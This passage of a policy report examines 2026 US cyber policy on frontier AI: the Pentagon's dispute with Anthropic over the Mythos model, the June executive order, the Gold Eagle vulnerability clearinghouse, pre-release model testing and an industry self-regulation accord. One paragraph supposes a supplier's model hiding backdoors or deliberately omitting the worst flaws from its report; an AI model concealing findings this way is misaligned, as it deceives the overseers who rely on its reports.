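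By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that CISA had access to Mythos. The agency may have received access without announcing it, since agencies do not always disclose which security tools they use. If it did not, the agency responsible for defending civilian networks had to respond to the autumn's attacks without a model that the NSA had reportedly had since April.

Ordinary purchases of Claude continued. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and that the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it. Some civilian agencies were therefore willing to buy from Anthropic again, so the trouble with Mythos probably had more to do with access and instructions than with the company.

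### Whether the two policies are consistent

In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic". A day later Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic still flagged as risk to defense industrial base, US official says*. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop, "It seems contradictory because it is." Lin, who had also seen a contradiction, took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not believe its own warnings. She noted that it had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

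The Pentagon could argue that using a model to find flaws is different from relying on its maker in battle. If Mythos misses a flaw, the agency is no worse off than before and can search again with another model. People can also check its findings before changing anything. But if a model refuses an instruction during a military operation, there may be no time to replace it. Anthropic also wants the government to find and fix flaws, so its objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons give it no reason to hold back on this work.

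A government can call a supplier both risky and indispensable without contradiction, because the more it depends on one company, the more harm that company can do by withdrawing. This is partly why Michael was so keen to argue that rivals would soon replace Anthropic.

This explanation works if the government worries that Anthropic might refuse some tasks, which is roughly what Katsas described, but not if it believes Anthropic is a hostile party that might hide backdoors in its models, as Michael wrote in March. A saboteur's model could find the weaknesses in classified systems and omit the worst ones from its report. Using Mythos is therefore consistent with the milder view of Anthropic that the appeals court accepted, but not with the view on which the government originally acted. Trump's order is also hard to defend on these grounds, because a danger in military operations is no reason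 to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This raises a further doubt about the Pentagon's position, because if such limits made a supplier a security risk, OpenAI should be one too. The two companies' contracts may differ in who decides whether a particular use is allowed. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, which is closer to what the Pentagon wanted. Even so, the similarity suggests that the dispute was at least as much about control and Anthropic's public criticism as about the two uses.

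The department would also find it hard to keep testing separate from operations if it followed Lyons's May proposal to use these models in decisions and operations, including attacks. Anthropic never refused to let its models be used for offensive cyber operations, but a commander who attacks with a model's help depends on it in just the way the designation is supposed to prevent. Project Glasswing allows only defensive work, so to use Mythos in an attack, the Pentagon would need a new agreement with the supplier it is trying to leave.

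## What came of the call for public-private partnership

The Pentagon's quarrel was with one supplier, but the officials who spoke in May wanted the government to work more closely with the whole industry. Lorrie King, of the White House cyber office, promised to "share actionable information" with companies, according to MeriTalk, and to work with AI labs to spread the best and most secure technology quickly. Paul Lyons, of the Pentagon, wanted companies to take on parts of the military's own cyber missions. In their quoted remarks, neither mentioned government testing of new models before release, which soon became the most disputed part of the policy.

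### Who owns the infrastructure

The CIA's Dan Richard said private owners held 80% of the nation's critical infrastructure, so "there is no solution that does not include private sector partners", Defense One reports.

The 80% figure is imprecise. The 9/11 Commission used 85% in 2004, and officials have quoted similar numbers since, usually without saying whether they meant companies, sites or customers. The share also varies by industry. Private companies own nearly all banks and telephone networks, but most Americans get their water from public utilities. Fortune (2026) points out that state and local agencies with few resources run some water systems and power distribution. A program that reached only companies would miss these agencies, which are among the owners that most need help.

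Richard's conclusion holds even if private owners have a much smaller share of the infrastructure. If they held only half, the government still could not patch that half by itself. But the argument doesn't settle whether the government should ask companies for help or order them to act. The government already sets binding security rules for privately owned nuclear plants, for example. Richard hoped for a common effort that was not "transactional", and the administration mostly chose to ask companies for help.

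His example of success was Ukraine. He said that after a decade of Russian intrusions the Ukrainians knew they could not defend their networks alone, and that companies stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with them when Russia invaded in 2022. Companies did help. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected new data-destroying software aimed at Ukrainian organizations and warned the government. Ukraine had just changed its law to let agencies store data with commercial cloud companies, and Microsoft and Amazon helped move much of that data to servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. SpaceX sent Starlink satellite terminals after a cyberattack disabled modems on another satellite network that the Ukrainian military used.

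Depending on a supplier also limited what Ukraine could do. Later in 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a request to extend Starlink coverage for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Emil Michael raised much the same problem with Anthropic when he objected to a company deciding which operations it would support. Cyberattacks on Ukraine also continued. Later in the war, Illia Vitiuk, head of the cyber department at Ukraine's security service, told a Washington conference that his team dealt with 10 to 15 serious attacks a day, according to GovCIO Media's *Ukraine Calls on Industry for Expertise in the Cyber War with Russia*.

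Richard said the US government was now in the "same position", which seems too strong. Companies gave Ukraine much of this help free, in an emergency, against an obvious aggressor, but American water utilities and hospitals need help for years, and somebody has to pay for it.

### What only the government may do

Lyons expected the line between government and industry operations to blur. He spoke of "offshoring some capability to the private sector to do parts of our mission", presumably meaning outsourcing. But he said that some activities were inherently governmental and that a "warfighter" had to carry them out.

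The limit comes from federal contracting law. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees have to perform it. Federal purchasing rules have long listed commanding military forces as an example. A company can build a missile, maintain it and train soldiers to use it, but an officer has to decide to fire it.

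A cyber operation is harder to divide up. Someone has to find a flaw, write an exploit, enter the enemy's network, explore it, and steal something or switch something off. Companies already sell flaws and exploits to governments, and the decision to cause damage clearly belongs to the military. Entering and exploring the network fall in between, because an intruder can accidentally crash a machine, which may belong to a hospital uninvolved in the conflict. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies have interpreted the limit cautiously and sharply restricted contractors in operations that might have real-world effects or harm third parties. The law firm thought government lawyers might treat the March cyber strategy as a chance to revisit those interpretations.

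Some legal obstacles would remain even if the interpretation changed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorization, so a company that attacked a hacker's server on its own initiative could face prosecution. Under the laws of war, civilians who take a direct part in fighting lose their protection from attack, which could make a contractor's staff lawful targets.

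Models like Mythos make the line even harder to draw. If a company's model chooses each step inside an enemy network, the officer who approved the target may have decided very little of what happens there. As models become able to work alone for hours, it matters more whether the officer has to approve each step or only the goal.

Lyons said only that the department was "working our way through that", and the executive order that Trump signed less than three weeks later does not address the question. Its one section on hacking directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally.

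### The order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21, a week after the breakfast, at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies, but he called off the signing at the last minute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the delay to doubts among Trump and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives. The version he later signed gave the government 30 days to examine a new model before release, down from 90. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

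The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals partly with repairing existing systems and partly with new models. Most of its tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days, which Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) works out as July 2 and August 1. The results of the main ones are:

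| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directive to speed up the defense of civilian agencies | July 2 | CISA issued new patching rules on June 10 |
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | July 2 | The White House announced it on July 14, when it was already taking reports |
| Classified tests of models' cyber abilities | August 1 | Unclear from public statements |
| Voluntary framework for early government access to models | August 1 | Unclear from public statements |

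The clearinghouse may have met its deadline, since the White House did not say when it was formed. The tests are classified, so agencies could have finished them on time without announcing it. Hindustan Times credits Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director until November, with implementing the order, which suggests at least some of this work went ahead. Other tasks were so vague that almost any action would have fulfilled them. The defense secretary, for instance, had 30 days to "prioritize" the defense of the Pentagon's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

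Trump also told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This instruction comes closest to what King described, and it would help the owners Project Glasswing was least likely to reach. But by autumn the most visible offers of this kind had come from outside the federal government. Anthropic had started its infrastructure program, and California had announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure.

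### Gold Eagle

The administration named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. Its main purpose is to keep organizations from duplicating work. If ten companies use AI to search the same open-source program, they may all find the same flaw and send the program's maintainers ten reports. A clearinghouse can discard the duplicates, check whether the flaw is real and tell the maintainers how urgent it is. It can also tell companies which code others are already searching. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the idea to Project Glasswing, with the government as coordinator.

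This would help overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down even before Trump signed the order. But Gold Eagle cannot require anyone to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. The order also provides no money for repairs. It asks the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing better ways to detect flaws with AI. Detection was already far ahead of repair, so grants for maintainers would have made more sense.

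Much of the system already existed. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that officials described a new platform for receiving reports, built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The full name they gave it matches that of VINCE, which the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes as CISA's main tool for disclosing flaws to software makers. CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for ordinary reports. The new part is probably the ability to take in large numbers of AI-generated reports and sort them before people check them.

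The administration was vague about who was in charge. At the launch it had not said which agency would handle daily operations, according to SC Media, while CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage the program. By September, Wiley's lawyers listed the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. CSIS had objected in June that the order put the Treasury in charge and gave only consulting roles to the agencies with most of the government's cyber expertise. The Treasury was chosen because Secretary Scott Bessent had been dealing with AI developers since April, when he quickly called in the heads of the big banks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But working well with banks does little to prepare the Treasury to check thousands of flaws in open-source code, so CISA's larger role by September looks like an improvement.

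In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House said companies had built a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would search for flaws using Anthropic's Mythos and other models. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

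The clearest later account came on October 28 from Jay Gazlay, who was running CISA's vulnerability work. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system sorting them first. But the White House had said three and a half months earlier that the program was already working. Gazlay did not give the number of flaws repaired, the best measure of success. The expected volume is plausible, given how many possible flaws Anthropic alone had found.

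Gazlay also thought that most flaws could be "safely ignored", and he wanted proof that an attacker could use a flaw before he told anyone to act. Models can produce that proof. He said his team had used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw in a widely used piece of software from one that could only interrupt service into one that let an attacker run code. He did not name the model, but CISA evidently had access to a capable one by October. If Gold Eagle can run such checks on every report, it could save maintainers a lot of work, but it would also create working exploits for flaws that nobody has patched.

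Security is a serious concern because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be valuable to foreign spies, and intruders got into an FBI database and a CIA system in the autumn. Banks also worry about confidentiality. The Treasury had promised to keep the results of their security scans private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a program meant to share findings across the government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them or how they could use them.

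### The law that protects sharing

The June order does not protect companies that take part. Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not address whether outsiders could obtain a company's reports through freedom of information requests, or whether regulators could use them in enforcement. For now, companies have to rely mainly on the 2015 information-sharing law for protection.

When a bank discovers an attack and wants to warn its competitors, its lawyers may worry that customers will sue over the data it shares, that regulators will punish the weakness it reveals, or that antitrust authorities will object to rivals exchanging information. The 2015 law offers protection against all three risks when companies share signs of an attack, or ways to stop one, for security purposes. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so it should cover many reports to Gold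 Eagle. Wiley's lawyers still advise companies to check that they are covered, because the law was not written for such a clearinghouse.

The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, through temporary funding bills. The latest extension ends on December 11, 2026. A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said Paul had not allowed any long-term extension to come forward.

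The damage so far seems limited. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information. He told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. He was more concerned about the government's contribution. CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun adding details to only some of the flaws in its database. Daniel blamed staff and budget cuts for both. Renewing the law would not by itself help the government share the useful information that King promised in May.

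Daniel proposed renewing the law unchanged for a few years to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thought its current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but he wanted it to explicitly mention things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

The House has already passed a partial update to the law in Section 1706 of its annual defense bill. The section would extend the law through 2035, define AI, and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. Thirty-five business associations urged Congress on November 1 to keep the section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

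On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a combined bill that would keep the government open and might include the defense bill, though some Democrats wanted it to cut off money for the war with Iran (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Two days later, Representative Joe Courtney predicted temporary funding into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). If Congress follows its recent habit, the temporary funding bill will also extend the 2015 law, but that was not certain as of December 5. A long renewal should become easier in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair.

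### Thirty days before release

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified tests to decide. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

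Latham & Watkins points out that the 30-day period comes before the first outside organizations get the model, which may be months before the public does. For Mythos Preview, the period would have begun in early March, about a month before Anthropic's announcement.

Thirty days may be too short for a thorough test. Anthropic's own staff took weeks to discover how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, though government testers would know what to look for. But a longer test can also delay defenders, who had a head start of roughly half a year with Mythos Preview. If they had waited for the government to finish, the draft's 90 days, which some people preferred, would have used up about half of that head start, and a 30-day test would have used up about a sixth. Officials could avoid much of the delay by testing while the developer is still running its own tests.

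CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. Most big AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. CSIS called the order a tentative step in the right direction, driven mainly by fear of the new models. It noted that the administration had considered going much further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had floated licensing AI models in roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

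CSIS also thought the order favored political over technical judgment, because it gave the White House chief of staff a role in this section. That criticism seems overstated. The agencies must consult the chief of staff, through the national cyber director, when they design the tests, but the head of the NSA decides which models qualify.

Companies' earlier agreement to testing can also count in favor of a voluntary system. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and briefed officials about it without any law requiring it to. A developer knows its model best and can slow down an inspection, so officials gain a lot from its cooperation. Cairncross, who had to make the system work, spoke in July of "standing shoulder to shoulder with America's brightest innovators". But the government would most need to test a model when its developer did not want to cooperate, and the order gives it no power to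 require a test. The order also expressly rules out using the relevant section to create a license or permit.

Davis Wright Tremaine raised the opposite worry, that officials might use the early access period to extract concessions from companies, and that a secret threshold would let them widen the review without public notice. Events soon gave this worry some support. In mid-June, before the framework was due, the administration imposed its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not break the terms of the order, because it acted under other powers. But a company that has seen the government cut off access to a rival's model will be reluctant to refuse a "voluntary" test.

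### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company promised controls to monitor its models for dangers including cyberattacks, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to see that problems get fixed.

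The government has no role in any of these four measures. They do not give officials early access to a model or require companies to report threats. The accord is therefore closer to self-regulation than to partnership. "They're going to police themselves," Trump told reporters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). He called the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force and carry no penalties.

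The accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which most people would not consider independent auditing. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI.

Self-policing can sometimes work. The day before the meeting, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Outsiders learned of this because OpenAI chose to tell them, and they would depend less on that choice if an auditor had a duty to report. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre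 expansion* (2026).

### A change of cyber director

Cairncross left on November 19, soon after the autumn outages. Two sources called the departure amicable, but two White House officials said the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pushed him out for lack of cyber expertise (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Hindustan Times cites a person familiar with the change who said Trump had supported firing Cairncross. He had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, and senators had questioned his experience before they confirmed him.

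His departure matters for the partnership because he had helped lead the response to Mythos, and the June order gives the national cyber director a consulting role in the clearinghouse, the patching directive and the testing of models. He had also clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of AI companies without burdening them. According to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026), Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. She had run security at large companies, including Unilever, so she knows the customer's side of the relationship better than he did.

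CISA had no confirmed leader either. Nick Andersen was its acting director in August, and on the day Cairncross left, senators were questioning Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. House Republicans introduced a bill in November to let CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories on a trial basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Another of their bills would create a board at CISA to investigate major incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, and the companies involved would face no liability. CISA would need the extra staff because it does much of the work of checking flaws and warning companies.

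### A warning about cryptography

The best example of King's kind of partnership came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain how to attack them, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

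A weakness of this kind is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. If the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, every program that uses it correctly is weak too. Two computers also have to use the same method to understand each other, so companies that make browsers, servers, phones and payment systems have to coordinate to replace it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already approved newer algorithms that could serve as replacements. They were designed to resist future quantum computers, and the two companies said the weaknesses did not affect them. Trump had signed a separate order in June to move federal systems to these algorithms and help critical infrastructure do the same.

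On December 2, three days before the companies made the discovery public, the government announced that it was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and infrastructure owners to strengthen their systems. It also urged organizations to switch to the new algorithms sooner. On the same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, issued a joint statement supporting the advice, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The Record reported that the US had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use.

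Telling the government first gave officials time to prepare and probably made their advice more persuasive, since most of the companies that would have to carry it out endorsed it at once. It is unclear whether the June order was responsible for this cooperation. The two companies that reported the discovery could have done so without a clearinghouse or a testing framework, and they reported it while Gold Eagle was still preparing for its main work. Both had strong reasons to cooperate, because their own systems depend on the same cryptography. They planned to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, which leaves months in which another developer could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.
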